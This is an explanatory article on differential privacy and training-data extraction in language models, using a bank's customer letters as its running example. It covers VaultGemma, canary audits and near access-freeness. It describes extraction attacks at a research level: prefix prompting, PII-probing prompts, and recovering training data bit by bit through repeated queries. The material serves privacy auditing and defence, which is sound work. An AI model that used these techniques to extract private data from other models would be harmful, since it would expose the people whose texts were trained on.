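Suppose one letter contains a random six-digit code, and an attacker has some procedure for extracting it. The procedure may use any prompts and any way of choosing tokens, and it ends with one guess. Let p be the probability that this guess is right when the bank trains without the letter. Taking "the guess is right" as the outcome in the definition of differential privacy gives

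Pr[right guess, letter included] ≤ e^ε · p + δ.

A model that never saw the letter can produce the code only by luck, so p averages one in a million over all possible codes. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the bound is 7.389 × 0.000001 plus a negligible δ, or about 7.4 in a million. Training on the letter can therefore make extraction about seven times as likely.

The bound cannot fall below δ. For a random 16-digit number, e^ε · p is less than one in a hundred trillion, but the bound stays at about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bank therefore needs a small δ as well as a small ε for a strong guarantee on long secrets.

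Differential privacy also limits how sure an attacker can be that a plausible letter the model prints was in the training data, so the attacker cannot rule out that the model made it up. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, the odds that a given letter was in the training data can rise by a factor of at most 7.4. By the formula in *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022), an attacker who started out 50% sure can become at most 88% sure, and one who started out 1% sure can become at most 7% sure.

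### Five copies, then seven

The bound changes quickly if the same code appears in several letters. Removing one copy from the training data can reduce the chance of extraction by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from δ, so removing k copies can reduce it by e^(kε). The group privacy bound for k copies is therefore

e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For the same code, ε and δ, this gives:

| Letters containing the code | Bound on extraction |
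|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00074% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | 120%, so no limit |

Applying differential privacy to the opposite outcome, a wrong guess, improves the last figure to 89%, which is hardly more useful.

Che and colleagues calculated the maximum amount by which k copies can raise any score between 0 and 1 that an auditor computes from the model, such as the probability it gives to a text. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the maximum increase is 0.46 for one copy and 0.63 for two, compared with 0.76 for two copies under the standard conversion. Repetition is therefore somewhat less harmful than the standard conversion implies, but the exact limit still reaches 0.95 with six copies.

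Deduplication helps here if it reduces several identical letters to one, but not if the same code appears in letters that otherwise differ.

### Protecting a sequence, a letter or a customer

The number of copies depends on the privacy unit. Language models usually train on token sequences of fixed length, and the simplest version of DP-SGD clips the gradient of each sequence. The customer in the earlier example has ten letters, so ε = 2 per letter becomes ε = 20 for the customer. If each letter fills three sequences and every sequence contains the customer's account number, ε = 2 per sequence becomes ε = 60. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, neither value protects an account number that an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing.

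For a guarantee of ε = 2 per customer, the bank must sample customers instead of letters, combine everything each customer contributes to the batch, and clip each customer's combined gradient to length C. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) credits McMahan and colleagues with showing that per-person guarantees are feasible with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

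Accuracy suffers because there are fewer customers than letters. If a million letters came from 100,000 customers and q is 1%, each batch contains about 1,000 customers instead of 10,000 letters. The noise in the total is the same, but the bank divides it by 1,000 instead of 10,000, so the average gradient is ten times as noisy. Clipping also means that a customer who wrote 100 letters has no more influence than one who wrote a single letter.

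The bank must also know whose data each text contains. If a husband's letter quotes his wife's account number, grouping letters by author protects him but puts her number in his unit as well as hers. A solicitor's letter may contain details of several clients. To guarantee protection for everyone mentioned, the bank would have to find all these mentions before training, which is much harder than sorting letters by sender.

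### What the attacker already knows

Attackers may not need the exact text. Balle and colleagues define a guarantee that also covers approximate reconstruction. They assume the attacker has the weights and knows the training algorithm and every record except one. A probability distribution π over the possible records represents the attacker's prior knowledge of the missing record. The bank chooses an error measure and the largest error, η, at which it would still count a reconstruction as a breach. Training is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack achieves an error of η or less with probability above γ.

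The error measure can cover only the details that matter. If a photograph shows a car, recovering the number plate may be a serious breach even if the background is wrong. For a letter, the bank might count only errors in the account number.

Let κ be the best chance of success for an attacker who knows π but never sees the model. Balle and colleagues prove that with δ = 0,

γ = κ · e^ε.

This has the same form as the extraction bound, with κ in place of p. Everything the attacker already knows goes into κ, which can make an enormous difference. A 16-digit card number has about 10¹⁵ possible values, because the last digit is a check on the others. If the attacker knows the six digits that identify the bank and has the last four from a receipt, only about 100,000 values remain. The table shows the largest possible chance of success for one guess, with δ = 0 and all candidates equally likely:

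| Candidates left | Without the model | ε = 2 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 7 in 10¹⁵ | 2 in 100 billion | 5 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.0074% | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A large ε can still prevent reconstruction when it no longer prevents membership inference. With ε = 20, the attacker may be able to tell almost perfectly which of two numbers was in the training data, yet have practically no chance of finding the number among 10¹⁵ candidates. Finding it takes about 50 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between two candidates. Each unit of ε multiplies the attacker's chance by at most e, or about 1.44 bits, so an ε of 20 provides at most 29 bits.

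The effect is strongest for records made of many unpredictable numbers. Suppose a record is a list of 100 numbers, and the attacker knows only that its Euclidean length is at most 1 and considers every such list equally likely. The chance of guessing the record to within a distance of 0.5 is 0.5¹⁰⁰. Even with ε = 50, the chance of reconstructing it that closely is at most about four in a billion.

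Real letters are far more predictable, and an attacker who knows the bank's standard phrases may need to find only a name and an amount. The bank must therefore estimate κ for each secret, and if it underestimates what attackers know, the calculated γ will be too low. Balle and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Training that strongly prevents exact reconstruction for every pair of candidates must satisfy differential privacy, with parameters that depend on how strong the prevention is. So the bank can accept a larger ε only by assuming that attackers are uncertain about the secret.

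In their experiments, they trained a second network to reconstruct the missing training image from a model's weights. It recovered recognisable images from small classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DP-SGD with a large ε stopped the attack with a negligible loss of accuracy. That result alone is weak evidence of safety, because the attack also failed without any privacy protection when the attacker did not know the model's initial weights.

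### Using the training settings instead of ε

The bound κ · e^ε holds for every procedure with the given ε, including ones that leak much more than DP-SGD. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) derives a tighter bound directly from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Under this bound, an attack's success probability is at most the largest probability that any event can have when the record is present, if that event has probability at most κ when the record is absent.

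When every step uses all the data, the answer is a short formula. T noisy views of the same record, each with noise σ, are worth as much as a single view with noise σ/√T. The bound is then

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

which resembles the calculation for randomised smoothing because both compare two shifted Gaussian distributions. Take 100 steps with σ = 10 and ten equally likely candidates. The bounds on the attacker's chance of picking the right one are:

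| Information used | Bound |
|---|---|
| Guessing without the model | 10% |
| ε ≈ 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ only | 99% |
| The 2022 bound from Rényi differential privacy | 52% |
| The 2023 bound from the noise itself | 39% |

The third row uses Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of powers of the probability ratio instead of giving a single ε and δ. If the batches are random samples, there is no such short formula, so Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation. This adds a small statistical error, like the α of randomised smoothing.

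To test whether the bound was higher than necessary, Hayes and colleagues built an attack that is given the candidates. It compares the noisy total from each step with the gradient each candidate would have produced, and picks the best match. On CIFAR-10 with ten candidates, the attack succeeded almost as often as the bound allowed at ε = 1, 10 and 100, so the bound could hardly be lower in these settings. Only the model's last layer was trained privately on CIFAR-10, and the model's accuracy at ε = 10 was 89.1%, compared with 93.9% without noise.

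Two models with the same ε and δ can therefore have different risks. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4, δ at 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 100, and adjusted the noise to fit each sampling rate. At a sampling rate of 0.01, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of picking the right candidate out of ten was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At a rate of 0.99, the bound was 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. A bank worried about reconstruction should calculate the bound from its own settings rather than rely on ε alone.

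Attackers at the bank are likely to be weaker than the one in the proof, who sees every noisy total and knows all the other letters. An attack that saw every total but had no list of candidates began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. These thresholds were measured for one attack, so they don't certify protection against others.

### How unpredictable must a secret be?

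An attacker who can query the bank's model may try thousands of prompts and keep a list of possible answers. Che and colleagues extended the bound to this case in August 2026. The attacker may adapt each prompt to earlier results and see the model's full probabilities for the next token, but must finish with a list of at most m guesses. The proof is short and sound:

1. Fix one possible secret. Differential privacy limits how much including the letter can raise the chance that this secret is on the list.
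2. Average this limit over all the secrets that the attacker considers possible.
3. If the model never saw the letter, the list cannot depend on which secret the letter contains. Its average chance of including the secret is therefore at most κ, the chance for the best m guesses made without the model.

The bound is again e^ε · κ + δ. It does not depend on the number of prompts, because prompting a model that never saw the letter reveals nothing new about the secret. More guesses do raise the bound. For the six-digit code with ε = 2, a list of 1,000 guesses raises κ to 0.1% and the bound to 0.74%.

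Che and colleagues also show that no better bound can follow from ε alone. They construct an ε-differentially private procedure that publishes a list of m candidates, chosen so that the list contains the true secret slightly more often than chance and exactly as often as the tightest form of the bound permits. Any improvement must therefore use further facts about the training method, as the 2023 bound does.

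The bank can turn the bound into a rule about secrets. Suppose it wants to keep the chance of extraction at or below τ, where τ is at most one half. With δ = 0, it is enough that the secret's min-entropy is at least

1.44ε + log₂(m/τ) bits.

Min-entropy measures how hard the most likely value of a secret is to guess. If that value has a probability of one in 2^b, the min-entropy is b bits. With ε = 8, one guess and τ = 0.1%, the secret needs at least 21.5 bits. A random six-digit code has only 19.9 bits, but a seven-digit code has 23.3, which is enough. If the attacker gets 1,000 guesses, the requirement rises to 31.5 bits, or ten random digits. Real secrets often have less entropy than random strings of the same length. For example, an eight-digit birth date has only about 36,500 plausible values.

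The same calculation shows when a successful extraction is evidence against a claim of differential privacy. In one simulation with ε = 1 and lists of four guesses, an attacker recovered an easily guessed canary 41% of the time, which did not violate the guarantee because it allowed up to 76%. The attacker recovered a random ten-bit canary only about 1% of the time. An auditor who plants a predictable canary and extracts it therefore learns nothing about whether the training was private.

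### Facts from other people's letters and shared secrets

The guarantee compares training with a letter to training without it, so it does not cover what the model can learn from the other letters. Suppose a couple have a joint account, and both have written to the bank about it. If the husband's letters are removed, the account number is still in his wife's. If a model trained without his letters reveals the number half the time, p is 50%, and the bound with ε = 2 is 93%. Che and colleagues treat everything the remaining records reveal as prior knowledge, which makes the theorem correct but gives the husband no protection for that number.

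A model can reveal a secret that its training data does not state. If many letters report that a flood damaged every house in a certain street, a model trained on them can infer that another customer in that street had flood damage, even if that customer's own letters are left out. Differential privacy deliberately allows such inferences, because the purpose of training is to learn general facts from many people's data.

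Like the poisoning certificates, the guarantee does not cover the supplier's original model. If that model had already memorised a letter from a leaked copy on the internet, private fine-tuning would not remove the text.

Secrets that belong to an organisation are especially exposed. If 50 staff emails contain the same door code, their clipped gradients can add up to 50C in the direction of learning it, and a guarantee of ε = 2 per email becomes ε = 100 for the code. Grouping the emails by author helps little if 50 different people wrote them. The training procedure treats such a code like any other common pattern, so the bank would have to find and remove it before training.

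Privacy loss also adds up across models. If the bank trains a new model every month on the same letters, an attacker who keeps all the versions can combine what they reveal. Twelve independent training runs, each with ε = 2, have a total ε of at most 24. A more careful analysis can often prove a smaller total, but it must count every version the bank has released.

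## Did the guarantee hold when language models were trained with it?

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the bank started from such a model, it would have less reason to worry about text the model had memorised before fine-tuning.

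VaultGemma's privacy unit is a single training sequence, rather than a document or a person. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also drew some documents more than once, up to seven times, and counted repeated sequences as separate units. In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

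### Why private training needs huge batches

In DP-SGD, a larger batch makes the average gradient less noisy. Google trained VaultGemma with σ = 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. With C = 1, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.0000012, compared with about 0.0006 for a batch of 1,000. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call this standard deviation the noise-batch ratio and use it to predict how well a private model will learn.

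Larger batches take more computation. Training a model takes roughly 6 · M · B · S · T operations, where M is the number of parameters, B the batch size, S the sequence length and T the number of steps. Halving B and doubling T makes little difference in ordinary training unless the batches are very large, but in private training it can make every step almost twice as noisy. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore does better with a smaller model and larger batches. Google also shortened VaultGemma's sequences so that it could fit more of them into each batch for the same amount of computation.

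McKenna and colleagues trained BERT language models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used the results to fit a function that predicts training error from model size, number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. They could then compare thousands of settings without training a model for each. The best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one for the same amount of computation, and well-chosen settings needed 5 to 100 times less computation than the baselines. Google refined the method for VaultGemma and predicted the model's final training error to within 1%.

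Extra computation sometimes brought almost no improvement. The approximate formula for ε in the previous section suggests why. If N is the number of sequences in the training set, then q = B/N, and rearranging the formula gives

σ/B ≈ √(T log(1/δ)) / (εN).

The batch size cancels out of the formula, which holds only when σ is fairly large. Until σ reaches that level, increasing the batch size lowers the ratio. Beyond it, a batch twice as large needs twice the noise, and the ratio falls only with more data, a larger ε or fewer steps. If the bank trained on a million letters with VaultGemma's ε, δ and number of steps, its noise-batch ratio would be several hundred times Google's, whatever batch size it chose.

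### Five years behind

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which has the same size but no private training, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
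| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. That seems slightly generous, because VaultGemma trails GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share, and its score on ARC-Challenge is hardly better than guessing among four answers. The HellaSwag scores may also not be comparable, because VaultGemma was given ten worked examples according to Google's model card but none according to the technical report.

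VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe, so private training doesn't explain the whole performance gap between it and Gemma 3. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, as expected if private training makes rarely stated facts hard to learn.

Nobody appears to have announced a larger language model trained privately from scratch since then. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

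### A million samples and no copies

Google ran the usual extraction test on VaultGemma, prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training-data samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. Near copies, with an edit distance of up to 10%, counted as approximate memorisation. VaultGemma produced no exact or near copies, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison produced some. If the samples were random, this result would put the extractable share of the training data below about three in a million, with 95% confidence.

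Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that this test largely missed the text most likely to be memorised. A uniform sample consists mostly of sequences that appear once, which language models rarely memorise even when trained without differential privacy. They used a benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept 14,460 after converting them to VaultGemma's tokens. Each passage is 100 tokens long and appears at least five times in the Pile. Its first 50 tokens serve as the prompt and have only one continuation in the Pile. The benchmark excludes continuations that the prompt already contains or that repeat themselves.

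With one attempt per passage, the models reproduced these shares:

| Model | Private training | Exact copy | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts and some randomness, the share of exact copies rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2. When the continuation had to match for 75 tokens, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3%. Diwan and colleagues put the reduction from private training at about 30%, but part of the difference may come from Gemma 2 having twice as many parameters. Llama is the same size as VaultGemma but had different training data.

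The results of the two tests are hard to reconcile completely. If even one in 1,000 of Google's samples had resembled the benchmark passages, VaultGemma should have reproduced about 76 of them. Such passages may be much rarer in Google's filtered data than expected, or the tests may differ in a way neither paper describes.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two answers contained details that matched real people. This is weak evidence of memorisation, as they acknowledge, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data. The prompts combined six templates with ten names, so at most 60 of them were different. Since the model always chose the most probable token, many of the 200 answers must have been identical, so the reported rate of 1% means little.

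### How many copies does it take?

One of the extracted passages contains a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random. VaultGemma completed the second half of the hash when given the first. A random guess would succeed less than once in 10²⁴ attempts, so the model must have learned the string from its training data.

Whether this contradicts the guarantee depends on how many training sequences contained the hash. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the group privacy bound on the probability of extracting it is about 4 in 10 million for five copies, 0.8% for ten and 46% for twelve. With thirteen copies, the formula no longer sets a limit. Five source documents could easily have produced thirteen copies, because Google drew some documents up to seven times, and three draws of each would make 15. A popular string may also appear on thousands of web pages.

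So the findings do not contradict the theorem, because they concern repeated text and the privacy unit is a single sequence. Diwan and colleagues themselves say that the guarantee does not cover these attacks. To refute the guarantee, someone would have to extract unpredictable text known to appear in only a few training sequences, and do so more often than the bound allows. Outsiders can't run that test without access to Google's training data.

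The investigation shows that the bank's repeated secrets, such as the door code in 50 staff emails, are a risk in practice as well as in the proof.

### Private fine-tuning on reports and code

Most organisations would fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Szep and colleagues repeated their hospital experiment with private fine-tuning, and also tested pathology reports and synthetic financial texts. These are the task scores for Llama 3.2 1B, each on a scale from 0 to 1 but with a different measure for each task:

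| Task | Texts in the collection | ε | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing follow-up plans | 26,306 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Extracting facts from pathology reports | 2,553 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Sorting financial texts | About 30,000 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Sorting financial texts | About 30,000 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

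Private fine-tuning kept about 92% of the improvement on follow-up plans but only 46% on the much smaller pathology collection. A smaller collection needs more noise for the same ε, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the amount of data.

The stronger version of the extraction test supplies a name's first letter. In this version, the follow-up model completed an average of 46 names correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 27 after private fine-tuning. The original model completed 25, so private fine-tuning added only about two.

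For Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 83 before fine-tuning, 48 after ordinary fine-tuning and 50 after private fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues take this as a sign that private training protects larger models less well. However, ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the number of names, so there was no increase for private training to prevent. There was little increase to prevent on the financial texts either, where the model completed 3,402 names before fine-tuning, 3,601 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3,563 after private fine-tuning at ε = 6.

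Preference training that favoured text with masked names cut the 8B model's count to three. That is a far better result than private fine-tuning achieved on the same test, but the method has no proven guarantee and may hide names without removing them. The private models' guarantee covers a single text, so a patient with several reports has only the weaker protection of group privacy.

The results for code look more favourable. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on 25 recent software projects, with ε at 0.1, 1 and 10. They prompted each model with the first half of each of 3,000 training snippets, allowed five attempts at each, and excluded snippets that the original model could already complete. Even at ε = 10, memorisation of licence texts fell by about 70%, and memorisation of statements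 that import other software almost disappeared. Memorisation of loops and conditions fell by only about 20%. Lowering ε from 10 to 0.1 made no significant difference.

Catal and colleagues found no significant loss on two programming tests, although the models became slightly worse at predicting unseen code. With only six models, their statistical test can detect a difference only if all six change in the same direction, so it could have missed a moderate loss. Their δ, one divided by the number of training examples, is also weak, because a procedure that published one random example in full would satisfy it. The training examples also overlapped, so a secret in one line of code could fall into more than one privacy unit.

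### Facts that the model no longer learns

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, examined whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and then asked it to write articles from their titles. An automated checker split each result into separate claims and compared them with the real article. These are the average shares of claims that passed:

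| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, the model gained almost nothing on science and perhaps lost a little on AI. Human raters, who checked 30 of the AI articles, broadly agreed that private training made the output less factual. Ramesh and colleagues did not test extraction, so their study shows how much private training reduced the quality of general text but not how much leakage it prevented.

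VaultGemma did worse than comparable models on the same test. Its share on science articles was 39.5%, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which used the same data mixture, and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although it was trained before these articles existed. On AI articles, VaultGemma's 43.2% was well above GPT-2's 27.7%.

A separate experiment with invented facts gives a likely reason. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over sentences about fictional places, repeating some facts more often than others. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even with 60. These results illustrate a direct consequence of the guarantee, which is that the model can barely learn a fact found in only one sequence because that sequence can barely change the model.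 The experiment was small, so its thresholds are a poor guide to how many repetitions VaultGemma needed.

Private training spread the model's predictions over more possible next tokens, so besides leaving such facts out, the model may be more likely to produce a wrong name or number. This might have little effect on the bank's sorting model, which relies on patterns shared by many letters. But a model that drafts replies could invent a charge for a loan that few letters mention.

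### Auditing a claimed ε with canaries

A customer who receives a finished model can't calculate its ε from the weights. An auditor who can add text to the training data can at least test the claim:

1. Generate many canaries in the same way, and put a random selection of them in the training data.
2. Train the model.
3. Measure how well the model predicts each canary, and guess "in" for those it predicts best.
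4. Count the correct detections and the false alarms, and calculate the smallest ε that would allow them.

The calculation uses the guarantee against membership inference. Ignoring δ and sampling error, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. If an auditor detects 20% of the canaries with a false-alarm rate of 1%, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.

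This is only a lower bound, because someone with better canaries or a better guessing rule might detect more. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of canary on a model with half a billion parameters. The usual kind gave a detection rate of 4.2% at 1% false alarms, which corresponds to an ε of at least 1.4. The paper's own canaries raised the detection rate to 49.6%, or an ε of at least 3.9. The model was trained without privacy protection, so even the better audit greatly understated what training could leak.

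Each of their canaries is an ordinary piece of text with one surprising token added. The token may be rare in the training data, unlikely according to the original model, or new to the vocabulary. A new token works well because no other training text affects how the model predicts it.

The number of canaries also limits what an audit can prove. Suppose an auditor recognises all 500 canaries in the training data and raises no false alarm on 500 that were left out. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%, so even if the canaries are treated as independent, this perfect result would prove only that ε is at least about 5.

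Panda and colleagues audited a language model trained with a proven ε of 4 and obtained a lower bound of about 1, so the true value lies between about 1 and 4. They describe this as the first informative audit of a language model in which the auditor trains only one model and cannot inspect the individual training steps. Earlier audits with access to every step came much closer to the proven limit, so much of the gap may be due to the auditor's limited access.

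### When the code does not match the proof

If an audit finds a lower bound on ε that is higher than the claimed value, the code or the calculation must be wrong. According to Panda and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Tramèr and colleagues used audits to find such errors.

A small programming mistake can invalidate the guarantee without making the model look worse. Suppose a programmer clips the average gradient of 100 letters to length 1 instead of clipping each letter's gradient first. One letter with a very large gradient can then determine the direction of the update. Removing that letter could change the clipped average by up to 2, but the noise was meant to hide a change of at most 0.01.

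Splitting a batch can also lead to errors in the amount of noise. Google processed each VaultGemma batch in 64 parts and added noise to each. Independent noise partly cancels, so the 64 parts together have only eight times the noise of one, and each part needs an eighth of the intended total. A programmer who gave each part one sixty-fourth of the total would add only an eighth of the required noise overall.

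A program can also form its batches differently from the way the proof assumes. The usual analysis assumes Poisson sampling, which produces the independent random batches described earlier. Shuffling the data and taking consecutive batches of equal size is simpler, but calculating ε as if these were Poisson samples can make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

Suppose q is 1% and training lasts 100 steps. With Poisson sampling, a given letter has a 37% chance of never entering a batch, so finding no trace of it in any step doesn't prove that it was absent from the data. Whatever the noise level, an outcome is at most 2.7 times as likely without the letter as with it. With shuffling, this limit no longer applies, because the letter is certain to appear in one of the 100 batches. If there is little noise, finding no trace of it can be almost conclusive evidence that it was absent.

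Google's engineers first loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches and then switched to Poisson sampling. This produces batches of varying size, but the hardware needs a fixed size, so they padded small batches and trimmed any that were too large. The published settings suggest room for 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences, and the average batch has 517,989. The standard deviation is about 720, so a batch would have to be almost nine standard deviations above average before Google trimmed it.

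An audit may miss this kind of error. If a developer claims ε = 4 but shuffling has raised the true value to 8, a lower bound of 1 from a canary audit is consistent with both values. The bank would need to inspect the training code, or have someone it trusts do so.

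## Can extraction be bounded without private training?

DP-SGD protects the weights themselves but lowers the model's accuracy. If outsiders can only query the model, the bank could instead train normally and limit what the model is likely to output. Near access-freeness (NAF) is a guarantee of this kind. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed it to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works, but the definition applies equally to private letters.

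For each protected text C, let safe_C be a model that never saw C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, output y and protected text C,

p(y | x) ≤ e^k · safe_C(y | x).

Summing this limit over all outputs that count as copies of C gives the same limit on the chance of copying. Suppose a model trained without a particular letter would print the account number in that letter once in a million attempts. If k is 2, the protected model prints it at most 7.4 times in a million.

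The inequality resembles differential privacy, but it limits only the outputs. A model whose weights contain every letter in full could satisfy it, so the guarantee gives no protection against someone who has copied the model file.

### Taking the lower of two probabilities

The basic method of Vyas and colleagues, CP-Δ, works as follows:

1. Split the training data into two parts, so that each protected text is in only one of them.
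2. Train an ordinary model on each part.
3. For each possible output, take the lower of the two models' probabilities.
4. Divide these values by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1.

For any letter, one of the two models was trained without it. The combined probability of an output is at most the probability that model assigns to it divided by Z, so k is at most ln(1/Z). The proof works for any training method and needs no added noise.

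CP-Δ works best when the two models differ only in what they have memorised. Suppose each prints its own memorised letter half the time, never prints the other's, and otherwise writes the same replies with the same probabilities. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each reply removes both letters. The remaining probabilities add up to one half, so k is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Nobody can do this calculation for every possible reply, so versions for language models combine the probabilities of one token at a time. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, give an example with ten possible tokens, one of which a model has memorised:

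| | Memorised token | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the secret | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Model that did not | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lower value | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| After dividing by Z = 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

Here k is ln(1/0.19), or about 1.66. The memorised token is still 5.3 times as likely as it would be without the secret, because the first model lowered the probabilities of the other nine tokens and the combined model keeps those low values.

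The probabilities of the tokens in a passage multiply, so their values of k add up. If every digit of a ten-digit customer number followed this pattern, the total would be 16.6. The chance of printing the number in one attempt would fall from 39% to 0.16%, compared with one in ten billion for a model that never saw it. For a 50-token passage with the same k per token, the total would be 83, which would allow the passage to be about 10³⁶ times as likely as under a model that never saw it.

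Even the 0.16% figure understates the risk. The memorised digit remains the most probable one at every step, so an attacker who can make the system always choose the most probable token gets the full number on the first attempt.

### Large bounds and repeated questions

Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness can permit verbatim copying. CP-Δ's k depends on the prompt and may be very large, and one of his constructions uses this. A hypothetical training procedure stores each text under a short description of its ideas, and the resulting model outputs the text when given the description.

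Suppose one of the bank's two models always answers a certain prompt with the same letter, while the other gives that letter a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every other reply, so after division by Z the combined model prints the letter with certainty. The theorem still holds, but k is about 115, so the bound rules nothing out. The bank would therefore have to calculate k for each prompt and refuse to answer when it is too large.

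Cohen's other construction has a small k for every prompt. The model answers each question with 0 or 1, and its answer to question number j is slightly more likely to be the j-th bit of the training data than the opposite bit. If it gives the right bit 50.5% of the time, k is about 0.01. But an attacker who asks the same question about 54,000 times can determine the bit with 99% confidence, and can recover the entire training set in the same way. Private training doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee covers the weights.

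Both models are artificial, but there is some evidence that ordinary models have similar weaknesses. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators protected by a related method. With specially written prompts, a single attempt copied the target image 8.5% of the time, and repeated attempts raised the rate to 77%. The original theorem uses a different method, so the result does not show exactly how that method would have performed.

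### Comparing preferences instead of probabilities

Segal and colleagues try to make k small for fine-tuned language models. Their method, SCP-Δr, divides each token's probability by the model's "typical probability", the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary. A spike on one token then has much less effect on the relative probabilities of the others.

In the ten-token example, the model that saw the secret has a typical probability of 0.0157. Its relative probabilities are 58 for the memorised token and 0.64 for the others, while the other model has 1 for every token. Taking the lower values and dividing by their sum gives 0.15 for the memorised token and 0.09 for each of the others, instead of 0.53 and 0.05. This much of the method is called CP-Δr. Its k is half the average difference between the two models' log relative probabilities:

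k = (1/2n) · Σ |ln(rp(y)/rq(y))|,

where n is the vocabulary size, and rp and rq are the relative probabilities. In the example k is 0.41. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a similar spike would give only about 0.0004, because the average would include thousands of tokens on which the models agree.

Real fine-tuning also shifts thousands of other tokens slightly, which makes k larger. SCP-Δr therefore smooths the two models before combining them. For each model, it keeps the relative probabilities of the ten tokens that contribute most to its difference from the base model (the model before fine-tuning). It uses the base model's relative probabilities for all other tokens. The two smoothed models can then disagree substantially on at most 20 tokens. Since the method also gives every token a probability of at least e⁻²⁰, k cannot exceed 0.025.

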